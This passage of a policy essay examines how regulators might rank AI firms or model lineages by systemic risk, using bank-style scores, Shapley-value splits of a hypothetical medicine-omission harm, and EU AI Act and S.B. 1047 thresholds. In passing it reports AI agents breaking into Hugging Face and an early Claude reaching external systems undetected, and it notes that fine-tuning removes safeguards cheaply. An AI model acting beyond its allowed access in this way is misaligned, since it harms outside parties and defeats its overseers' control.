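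Supporters of the marginal-risk test can accept these objections and keep the test. It compares the world with the release to the world without it, and its definition doesn't limit the comparison to the present. A developer could estimate the difference over the years in which people are likely to use the model, including improvements in tools and changes to closed services. It could also count benefits to defenders, such as security researchers who need to study a model closely. Such an estimate would be much more speculative, and Bengio and colleagues already consider it difficult to predict a release's effect on risk.

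In August 2026, Trump administration officials told developers that open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron would be exempt from planned voluntary safety tests, Pardesi and Dey report. A decision to exempt open models based only on the test incidents of 2026, which involved models that the developers or their contractors were running, could be out of date within a year. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability.

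### Harms that have not happened yet

Bengio and colleagues think AI has very likely contributed to the growth in phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. They think it has played a limited role in data theft so far, probably a smaller one than other causes. AI companies that investigated covert influence campaigns have found little evidence that people widely shared the AI-made content. These findings do not separate harm involving open models from harm involving closed ones.

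A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If such events occur at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is:

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If catastrophes happened once every twenty years on average, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in three years. If they happened once a year, the chance would be about 5%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be reasonable evidence against a yearly rate but almost no evidence against a rate of one every twenty years, which could still be an unacceptable risk if each event killed thousands of people.

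The formula also assumes a constant rate. Developers keep releasing more capable models, so a quiet period with weaker models provides limited reassurance about stronger ones. Developers assess the risk of biological weapons mainly through tests. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners.

Records can also lag behind events. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later. An early version of Claude had already reached external systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

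## How much does a ranking change with the unit it counts?

A regulator could rank the firms that train models, the lineages descended from those models, or the firms that run the models for customers. That choice can change the order a great deal, even if people's use of AI stays the same.

### Four rankings of one market

Suppose regulators can measure the use of AI models in standard units of, say, a billion tokens. Developer A keeps its weights private and serves 50 units of its own model. Developer B publishes its weights and serves 5 units itself. Host C serves 40 units of B's model, and software firm D serves 5 units of a version it has fine-tuned. The market totals 100 units, half on each base model.

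The regulator applies the bank formula with use as the only indicator. If it counts what each developer serves, its sample contains only A and B, with 55 units between them:

$$A = \frac{50}{55} \times 10{,}000 \approx 9{,}091 \qquad B = \frac{5}{55} \times 10{,}000 \approx 909$$

If the regulator instead credits each lineage with all the use of its base model and descendants, A's and B's lineages score 5,000 each. If hospitals then add 50 units of use by running B's model privately on their own computers, the total rises to 150. A's lineage falls to 3,333 and B's rises to 6,667, although A has lost no customers.

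The regulator could also rank whoever serves the model. A then scores 5,000, C scores 4,000, and B and D score 500 each.

| What the regulator counts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use that each developer serves | 9,091 | 909 | not ranked | not ranked |
| Use of each lineage | 5,000 | 5,000 | not ranked | not ranked |
| Use of each lineage, including private use | 3,333 | 6,667 | not ranked | not ranked |
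| Use that each firm serves | 5,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 500 |

B's highest score is 13 times its lowest. The example has so few firms that every score is far above the bank cut-off of 130, so only the scores' order and proportions matter here.

The private use doesn't belong to any firm that the regulator could sensibly rank. If 500 hospitals shared those 50 units equally, each would have a tenth of a unit and score about 7 points. Together they would have as much use as A, but none would come close to making the list.

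Units of use measure reach, not danger. A regulator could give clinical use more weight, but the weight chosen would also affect the ranking. If clinical use counted ten times as much and only D's 5 units were clinical, D would have 50 of 145 weighted units and tie with A at 3,448 points.

Rankings of real companies also depend on what researchers count. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news reports and press releases. After filtering, the network contained 4,520 organisations connected by investments, supply deals, partnerships and other ties. Google had the most ties and most often lay on the shortest route between two other organisations. OpenAI ranked first on PageRank, which gives more credit for links with well-connected organisations. The chip designer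 Nvidia had the most organisations within two steps downstream.

Cen and colleagues ranked the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first when they scored how far upstream each supplier was, but it was not among the fifteen organisations with the most ties. When they looked only at the supply of models, Together AI, which hosts open models, came narrowly ahead of Amazon. For their main analyses, they counted Google DeepMind as part of Google rather than as a separate organisation. Bank regulators make the same kind of decision when they define a consolidated group.

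These rankings count publicly reported ties, so they omit private deals and don't measure use. The search also started from 36 model providers, so it covers firms close to them most fully. A hospital that downloads an open model doesn't sign a deal, so it would probably not appear in the network.

### Dividing one harm among several firms

Each of the four rankings assigns a unit of use to one firm or one lineage, but a harm may happen only because several firms' decisions combine. Suppose B's model tends to treat two medicines with similar names as the same drug, and D's fine-tuning on clinical notes trains it to delete repeated items. Neither tendency causes trouble alone, but together they make the model leave a medicine out of a discharge summary.

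If D sells this version only through its own service, the mistakes cause 6 units of harm. If C hosts it too, more hospitals use it and the harm rises to 12. No other combination of the three firms causes any harm.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group produces together. The participants join one at a time, and each receives credit for the amount by which the total rises when it joins. Since the credit depends on who joined earlier, the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. For B, C and D there are six orders:

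| Order of joining | B adds | D adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, D | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| D, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D, C, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, D | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C, D, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 2 |

These averages are the Shapley values. B and D have equal shares because neither can cause the harm without the other, and C has a smaller share because B and D can cause half of the harm without it. The shares add up to 12, the whole harm. In general, participant $i$'s share is:

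$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right]$$

$n$ is the number of participants, $P_i$ is the group that joined before participant $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the harm a group causes.

### What bank researchers learned from it

Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, used the Shapley value to divide a financial system's risk among its banks. They measured that risk as expected shortfall, the system's average loss in a small set of very bad outcomes, rather than as the harm from one event. They needed this figure for every possible group of banks, from single banks to the entire system.

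In one of Tarashev and colleagues' hypothetical systems, ten banks differed only in size. The largest was about five times as big as the smallest, but its share of the risk was almost ten times as high, because large banks play a disproportionate part in the worst outcomes. The researchers then studied 20 large international institutions using data from the end of 2007. One of the smallest contributed the fourth-largest amount of risk because it was relatively likely to fail, and the G-SIB score ignores the likelihood of failure.

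The Basel Committee considered estimating each bank's contribution with a model of this general kind. It chose indicators instead because the models were at a very early stage, their results might not be robust, and they might not capture every way a bank was important. Tarashev and colleagues had suggested sorting banks into a few broad groups rather than relying on exact estimates.

They also varied how strongly ten banks in a system of 20 depended on a shared source of risk. As that dependence rose from well below the other banks' level to well above it, the ten banks' share of the total risk grew from 44% to about 60%. Hospitals that use the same base model also share a source of risk. The banks' shared source might be the housing market, which no single company made, but one developer trained and published the hospitals' base model, so a regulator has to decide whether the developer's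 share should reflect that.

Researchers have faced a similar question about loans between banks. If a borrowing bank fails, its lender may fail too, and the lender's creditors then lose money. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, compared attributing this extra risk entirely to the lender with splitting it equally between lender and borrower.

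In one hypothetical system, a bank at the center borrowed from four others. The loans raised expected shortfall from 4.01% to 4.95% of the system's size. Splitting that 0.94 percentage-point increase equally between the borrower and the lenders as a group would put 0.47 points on the borrower and about 0.12 on each lender. No other bank's failure could bring down the borrower, but its total share of the risk was still more than 60% larger than any single lender's.

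An open-weight developer is rather like the borrower, since a flaw in its model can harm other firms' customers while its own business carries on. A regulator that counted only the firms where patients were harmed would be doing the same thing as the lender-only method.

### What happens when a second open model exists

Suppose developer E publishes an open model with the same flaw as B's, and D could have used either. The harm is still 6 if D has either model and 12 if C also hosts the result. The four participants can be ordered in 24 ways.

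B now adds something only if it joins after D and before E, which happens in four of the 24. In two of these C has already joined, so B adds 12, and in the other two it adds 6:

$$\phi_B = \frac{2 \times 12 + 2 \times 6}{24} = 1.5$$

E's share is also 1.5. C's rises to 2.5, and D's rises to 6.5 because the harm cannot happen without D but can now happen without either developer. B's share has fallen by 70%, although its model, its customers and the harm are unchanged.

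The two developers together account for 3 units, less than the 5 that B had alone. If ten developers published equivalent models, each would have a share of about 0.06, and all ten together would have about 0.64 out of 12. A regulator that looked at one release at a time could call every one minor, even though there would have been no harm if none of the ten had published.

This happens because the regulator treats each developer as a separate participant. If it treated all the equivalent open models as one participant, their combined share would be 5 however many models there were, and the shares of D and C would go back to 5 and 2. The choice between counting firms and counting groups of models therefore changes the division of a single harm as well as the ranking by use.

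Drehmann and Tarashev faced a related choice. To measure a bank's contribution, they had to imagine the system without it, and so decide what the other banks would do with the money they would have lent to it. They assumed those banks would buy a risk-free asset. The equivalent assumption for AI is that without B's model, D would have no flawed model to use, which puts B's share at 5. If a regulator instead expects D to switch to E's model, B's share is 1.5. The second assumption is more realistic when open models are easy to exchange, but it gives every developer a small share.

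E's share of 1.5 may seem unfair, since its model did not cause the harm. Such a share makes little sense in a lawsuit over past injuries, but it makes more sense in a forecast of future harm, where D might choose either model. Before using these shares, a regulator would have to decide whether its list concerns past harm or future risk.

Lawyers know a version of this problem as overdetermined causation. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, each person who lit one can argue that the house would have burned anyway. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the Shapley value to such cases. This avoids the absurd conclusion that nobody is responsible. In the example with E, the developers' shares are positive but become very small as more models appear.

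A ranking could also account for the order in which things actually happen. Garratt, Webber and Willison's *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* uses a version of the Shapley value in which order matters. D and C cannot work with B's model until B publishes it, so a regulator might allow only the orders in which B comes first. In the original case with no E, D's share would then be 9 and C's would be 3. B's would be zero, because a published model causes no harm until someone uses it. Averaging over all orders, including impossible ones, keeps the earliest firm in a supply chain from escaping responsibility, though it may look artificial.

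### Counting the whole harm against every firm

The simplest alternative is to count the full 12 units against every firm that took part. A regulator could also calculate how much less harm there would have been without each firm. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, calls this difference an agent's counterfactual impact, and prefers the Shapley value because counterfactual impact can give strange results when several parties are involved.

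| Method | B | E | D | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, without E | 5 | – | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Shapley value, with E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Harm that disappears without the firm, without E | 12 | – | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| Harm that disappears without the firm, with E | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Whole harm against each firm involved | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

Once E's model exists, removing either developer alone changes nothing, so both score zero. A marginal-risk test at the time of release uses the same calculation. If B published first, its release would have made all 12 units possible and E's would have added nothing, so E would pass even if it were just as careless as B.

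Counting the whole harm against each firm avoids the problem with substitutes. B's model was part of what happened, so B scores 12 whether or not E exists. But the regulator then counts the same 12 units three times. Drehmann and Tarashev avoided a similar mistake by leaving losses on interbank loans out of their total, because those losses eventually fall on some other bank's owners or creditors.

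Double counting makes long supply chains look more dangerous than short ones. Suppose A also causes 12 units of harm, but trains, adapts and hosts its model itself. If each firm is scored on all the harm it was involved in, A, B, C and D all have 12 units and score 2,500 points each. The three firms behind B's model together have 7,500 points, while A has 2,500 for the same amount of harm. Shapley values would avoid this distortion, giving A 5,000 points, B and D 2,083 each, and C 833. A regulator could also avoid it by comparing firms only with others in the same role, in which case A and B would tie as developers.

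Double counting is less of a problem in court. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any one wrongdoer but cannot collect it more than once, and the wrongdoers can then divide the cost among themselves. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes applying this rule to AI when nobody can separate the firms' contributions to the harm. Otherwise, Hilbert would set each firm's share by how specific its intentions were and how far it could foresee the harm. Hilbert also suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for open models from their developers towards deployers and users.

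*How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) shows that weighted Shapley values can also divide damage by misconduct, not only by causation. Suppose B published a clear warning about similar drug names and D ignored it. If D therefore carries twice the weight of each of the others, the shares without E become B 3.5, D 7 and C 1.5.

Dividing the harm can weaken a firm's reason to prevent it. If B could prevent 12 units of harm by removing the flaw at a cost of 8, it would have no financial reason to do so when it expected to pay for only 5 units. Van Velthoven and Van Wijck note in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* that sharing rules tend to be inefficient when several causes act jointly. They think the important question is whether the separate risks add up, and the risks in this example don't.

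Charging each firm for the whole harm would give B a reason to spend the 8. But if D could fix the problem for 3, both firms might pay for a fix when D's would have been enough. Under the original Shapley shares, D would expect to pay 5, so it would have a reason to make the cheaper fix. Charging each firm for the whole harm is therefore not always better, even as an incentive.

### Who holds the figures

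A ranking by use needs comparable figures from every firm that serves a model. A, B, C and D all have logs, and a law could require them to report totals without revealing what customers wrote. To rank lineages, the regulator would also need to know which base model each host was running. Only the hospitals know how much they use their private copies, and they may have no reason to record it in the units the regulator wants.

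The Shapley value needs much more information, because it requires an estimate of the harm from every possible combination of participants. Four participants have 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and 20 have more than a million. Researchers can calculate Shapley values for banks because they have estimates of each bank's size, how likely it is to fail and how its fortunes move with those of other banks. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) assumes that the loss when a bank fails is 55% of its liabilities. Regulators have no market price from which to work out how often B's model and D's fine-tuning would together omit a medicine.

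Testers could run some of the combinations as experiments by giving the same clinical notes to B's base model, D's version and a version that D fine-tuned from E's model, then counting the omissions. They would need B's public model, D's training data and a sample of real hospital notes. To estimate the harm from these omissions, they would also need to know how often a doctor or pharmacist noticed the mistake, and C would have to provide the number of summaries its customers produced.

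No single firm has all of this. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), firms in a supply chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A risk may also come from how different firms' work interacts and remain hidden until someone uses the finished system. In the example, both B and D could test their own work honestly and find nothing wrong. Hopkins (2025) adds in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the redundancy and established practices that help other industries isolate and correct failures.

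Better records would help assign responsibility. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table that scores each party's responsibility for each harmful event in several categories. An investigator could fill in the table with only a list of the parties, but would need full records of where each component came from to base the scores on causes. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) describes a method for tracing a model's behaviour to particular stages of its training, which might help separate B's contribution from D's. The method's results are not definitive evidence of fault, because each stage may reflect many earlier choices.

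Counting the whole harm against each firm requires the least information, since the regulator needs only the size of the harm and the names of the firms involved. Identifying the firms would still be difficult if D had never disclosed its base model. To get around this, the regulator could make firms supply the evidence. Hilbert cites the American Superfund law on polluted land, which he describes as requiring each contributor to show that it was not responsible for its share. Under a similar rule, D would have a reason to disclose that it built on B's model, and B would have a reason to keep its test results.

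Hilbert's other examples avoid most of the work of attributing harm. American vaccine makers pay a tax on every dose into a fund that compensates people for injuries, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on AI would require only usage figures. In the invented market, A would pay for 50 units, C for 40, and B and D for 5 each, while the hospitals' private copies would add nothing to the fund unless the hospitals reported them.

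## Should models be ranked instead of the firms that develop them?

When an open model passes from its developer to a host and then to a hospital, the organisation in charge changes but the weights stay much the same. A regulator could therefore rank models, while the law sets which organisation is responsible for each one. The European Union's AI Act already works partly this way. American state laws mostly start with the company, and two American scholars have defended that approach in detail.

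### Why the model might be the better unit

A flaw such as the medicine error is copied along with the weights, so a ranking should count all use of a model, whoever runs it. In the invented market, this method gave B's lineage 6,667 points, while B scored 909 for the use it served itself. The higher figure is a much better guide to how many patients the error might affect.

Regulators can also test a model. With published weights, two laboratories in different countries can run the same clinical notes through the same file and compare the results without the developer's help. The laboratories can also study what the model could do after an attacker modifies it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A test of a model behind an API covers only the version the developer was running that day.

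Another reason to rank models comes from two opponents of model-based rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) contrast banks with drug companies. American law regulates medicines product by product, partly because a company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure inside a bank, however, can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think AI development resembles banking, which is persuasive for a model behind an API, since the developer can change it at any time. Published weights are more like the pill, because the developer can't change copies that others have downloaded. The comparison is imperfect because users can retrain the weights, and new software can make an old model more capable.

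### How a model enters the European class

The AI Act puts duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, even for free. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways for a model to enter this class.

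One is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this above $10^{25}$ operations of training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the trade news site PPC Land (2025) reproduces, include an approximate formula for a common type of large language model:

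$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

$C$ is the training compute, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 50 trillion tokens would come to:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{13}) = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

That is three times the threshold. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Because providers plan their computing in advance, they may have to give notice before training ends.

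The provider can argue that its model is exceptional, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out its duties while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot get its model out of the class by pointing to its safeguards, however good, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* proposes a reading of Article 51 that would allow this.

The Commission doesn't tie "the most advanced models" to a fixed level of ability, so the standard rises as leading models improve. If a developer publishes a model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations while its rivals use ten times as much, it could reasonably argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, even if thousands of organisations are about to adopt it. The model's popularity would then matter only if the Commission used its separate power to designate the model.

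### Counting users who never registered

To designate a model, the Commission has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. There are seven criteria, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users.

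Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer with 12,000 EU business customers for its API would clearly meet this threshold. If 12,000 firms downloaded the model anonymously, they probably would not count as registered. The Commission could still use downloads as evidence, because the criterion covers market impact in general, but the presumption works best for developers that already know who their customers are.

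Annex XIII also doesn't specify whether users of models derived from a base model count toward the base model's total. If they don't, a popular base model could stay below 10,000 business users even if hundreds of its fine-tunes each had a few hundred.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the class and keep it up to date. This would be the closest thing in AI law to the annual list of banks, although the class has no tiers. The provider of a model just over the threshold has the same basic duties as the provider of a model with a hundred times the compute.

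### What open-source developers still have to do

Providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. If they are outside the EU, they don't need to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose these exemptions if their model is classified as posing systemic risk.

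To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, subject only to limited conditions such as crediting the original developer or proportionate safety restrictions. The licence can't limit the model to research, for example, or require companies with many users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have included that second restriction, so those models probably wouldn't qualify. A provider also loses the exemptions if people can get the model only through its own paid service.

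The exemptions depend on the licence and on whether the model is in the systemic-risk class. The developer of a small model used in thousands of hospitals could still qualify until the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. The software firm that fine-tuned the model would have to rely on the public information about its capabilities and limitations that the exemption requires. If the developer was abroad, the Commission would have no local representative to contact about a fault.

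### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A firm that changes someone else's model significantly enough becomes the provider of the modified model. The guidelines' rough test of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model above, which took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, the threshold is $10^{25}$.

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes this model on a billion tokens of clinical notes:

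$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

This is 0.002% of the original compute, so the firm does not become the provider of a general-purpose model. It would need about 17,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

Now suppose a larger company continues training the same model on 20 trillion tokens of scientific text:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

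This company becomes a provider because it used 40% of the original compute. Since the original was in the systemic-risk class, the law presumes that the new version is too. The company must notify the Commission and assess the risks, but its documentation need only cover what it changed.

Compute is a poor guide to some of the most dangerous changes. Researchers have undone one kind of safeguard with fewer than 100 training examples. At 1,000 tokens each, 100 examples would take about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or one 500-millionth of the compute used to train the original model. A change that small might still significantly affect the model's systemic risk. The guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative", which leaves some room to treat a firm that makes such a change as a provider. However, the European Commission has also said that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional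 circumstances, specifically when they exceed the threshold.

The Commission defends the line by arguing that the original provider can't foresee the effects of such a large modification. But removing a model's refusals is easy to foresee, since people do it to almost every popular open model. By the same reasoning, the original provider should consider it in its risk assessment before publishing the weights.

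If a firm can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold for being a provider falls to a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. A firm that used $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations on the example model would be a provider if the developer had kept its compute secret, but would be well below the threshold if the developer had published the figure.

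Successive modifications could also match the compute used for the original training without any firm reaching the one-third threshold, for example if five firms each added 20%. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly for the future. It also acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

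### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus had taken effect on 27 July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but not the power to fine model providers.

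The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Arabic news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the 30 companies to the safety questions. It adds that Chinese firms were among the recipients and that a request does not establish a breach.

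In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three policy organisations argue that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The first route into the class depends on a developer's claim about its compute, so a developer that underestimated its compute could delay its classification.

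By early December, the Commission appeared not to have fined any model provider or ordered a model off the market. Such an order could remove the official download page for published weights, but people could keep using existing copies. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and these include many of the most downloaded open models. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the extension does not apply to it.

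### What counts as one model?

A regulator can't rank models until it decides what counts as a separate model. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, a model begins with its main training run, and everything its provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the Commission had considered treating a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original compute. In the final version, the compute threshold applies only to modifications by other firms, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes.

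As a result, the number of models can depend on who did the training. If the original developer trains a model further with 40% more compute, there is still one model, and a regulator would count the users of both versions together. If another company does the same training, there are two models with two providers, although both versions may contain the same medicine error. A ranking by reach would make more sense if it counted the lineage in both cases.

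Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and takes hardly any computing. The guidelines nevertheless add up the compute that went into all the combined weights. Two models that each took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations would fall below the systemic-risk threshold, but merging them would produce a model above it, with $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. It is less clear who would be the provider, because the one-third rule concerns the compute used for the modification, and the person who merged the models may have used an ordinary computer for a few minutes.

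The rules work the other way for distillation. Suppose a developer uses 10 trillion tokens of answers from the $3 \times 10^{25}$ model to train a smaller one with 30 billion parameters:

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 1.8 \times 10^{24}$$

The developer counts this figure, plus the compute that generated the answers if they are not public, but doesn't have to count the compute that trained the first model. The new model could therefore gain much of the first one's ability and remain well below the threshold. A regulator ranking lineages would have to decide whether to include distilled models, and might have to rely on the developer to disclose the source, since comparing weights would not reveal it.

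Compression is easier to deal with. It requires little or no training, so a compressed copy usually won't have a new provider, and rankers can reasonably add the copy's users to the original's. The copy may still make different mistakes, so a safety test of the original doesn't fully cover it.

### California's answer for derivatives

California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also started with models. According to *Legal Considerations*, the final version covered any model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A fine-tune of a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost over $10 million.

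The European threshold scales with the compute used to train the original model, whereas California's was fixed. For a base model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, the two are almost the same, at $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$. For a base model trained with ten times as much compute, the European threshold is 11 times California's. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed threshold could therefore count a modest change to a very large model as a new model.

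S.B. 1047 also covered changes below its threshold. It classed exact copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software as "derivatives", and would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that they didn't create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This came close to making a developer responsible for every model derived from its own. The bill's requirement to be able to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled. An open-weight developer might still have objected that it couldn't take reasonable care over changes it would never see, but it could have taken that care before release, when it could still decide not to publish the weights.

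### Risks that no model contains

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should start with the companies developing the most powerful systems. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. They consider training compute an unreliable sign of danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly would not have met S.B. 1047's compute threshold. Models like this also perform better when given more time to answer, so their abilities depend partly on how much computing the user can afford.

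Better thresholds wouldn't address their deeper objection that some risks aren't in any model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and build its own systems with it. An employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. A company could also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger would depend partly on its staff and other software.

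They add that developers combine models. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass a safety test, but the agent could query the weaker model. A regulator that examined each model separately would miss the combined risk, as with AIG's swaps and securities lending.

Later events give their argument some support. A test of the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face might have revealed its hacking ability, but not that OpenAI would miss the warning signs. That was a failure in how the company worked, and a rule for companies could address it by requiring reporting and escalation procedures.

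Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a law can define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, and requiring a full report after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all their systems, both at regular intervals and before any major decision. Each company could then divide its systems into models however it liked.

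Ranking developers works well while they keep the weights. Once the weights are public, a hospital needs to know exactly which file contains a medicine error, and so does anyone who has built on that file. Even a regulator that placed every duty on companies would need precise names for published versions.

### A billion-dollar threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that this wording is illustrative. A law could use a different amount, count only spending on compute, or apply company-wide rules to any developer that had trained a sufficiently large model. They expect companies' spending to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to update the threshold less often.

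A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among three subsidiaries that spent $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law can already deal with this, for example through the tests of common control in banking regulation. Counted together, the subsidiaries would have spent $1.2 billion. The bank score treats a consolidated group the same way, and this approach should work for AI companies that share an owner. It can't cover a software firm that downloaded the weights, because the developer doesn't control that firm.

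Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise legislators to choose thresholds according to what they want a policy to achieve. They note that American law uses a threshold of $250 billion in consolidated assets to single out banks for closer supervision, and they mention the number of users as one way to measure an AI model's downstream impact. Research spending is a sensible measure for finding companies that may create new dangers, but it is much less useful for finding models that many people already rely on.

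Suppose developer A spends $3 billion a year on research and sells access to its models. Developer B spends $150 million and publishes a model that becomes the most common base for hospital software. The threshold would cover A but not B. Lowering it to $100 million would cover B, but also other companies whose models hardly anyone uses. If B then cut its spending to $50 million the following year, it would no longer be covered, even though hospitals still used its model.

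### The gap behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the most advanced ones could help many people cause serious harm, and rules for the leading companies might then be inadequate. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those other systems.

They do consider some options. Another set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms were developing the dangerous systems, but they doubt this would last. Governments could restrict the possession and use of powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

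They wrote in July 2025 about a possible future. A year later, the short lag in hacking ability between leading and open models is better evidence that abilities spread quickly than that the spread is dangerous, since investigators can rarely trace a real attack to an open model. But if a regulator waits for clear evidence that an ability is dangerous in the hands of a leading company, it may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

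Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for leading companies would still be necessary in such a world, because new kinds of risk will tend to appear there first. This is a good argument, and the delay strengthens it. If those companies had to report dangerous new abilities promptly, regulators would get several months' notice of what open models might soon be able to do. They could use that time to prepare tests that apply to open models themselves, however much their developers spend on research.

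### Finding someone to hold responsible

A model can't pay a fine or correct its own errors, so even a ranking of models needs a person or organisation responsible for each entry. Under the AI Act, that is normally the provider. If a group of volunteers develops a model, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a firm that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead.

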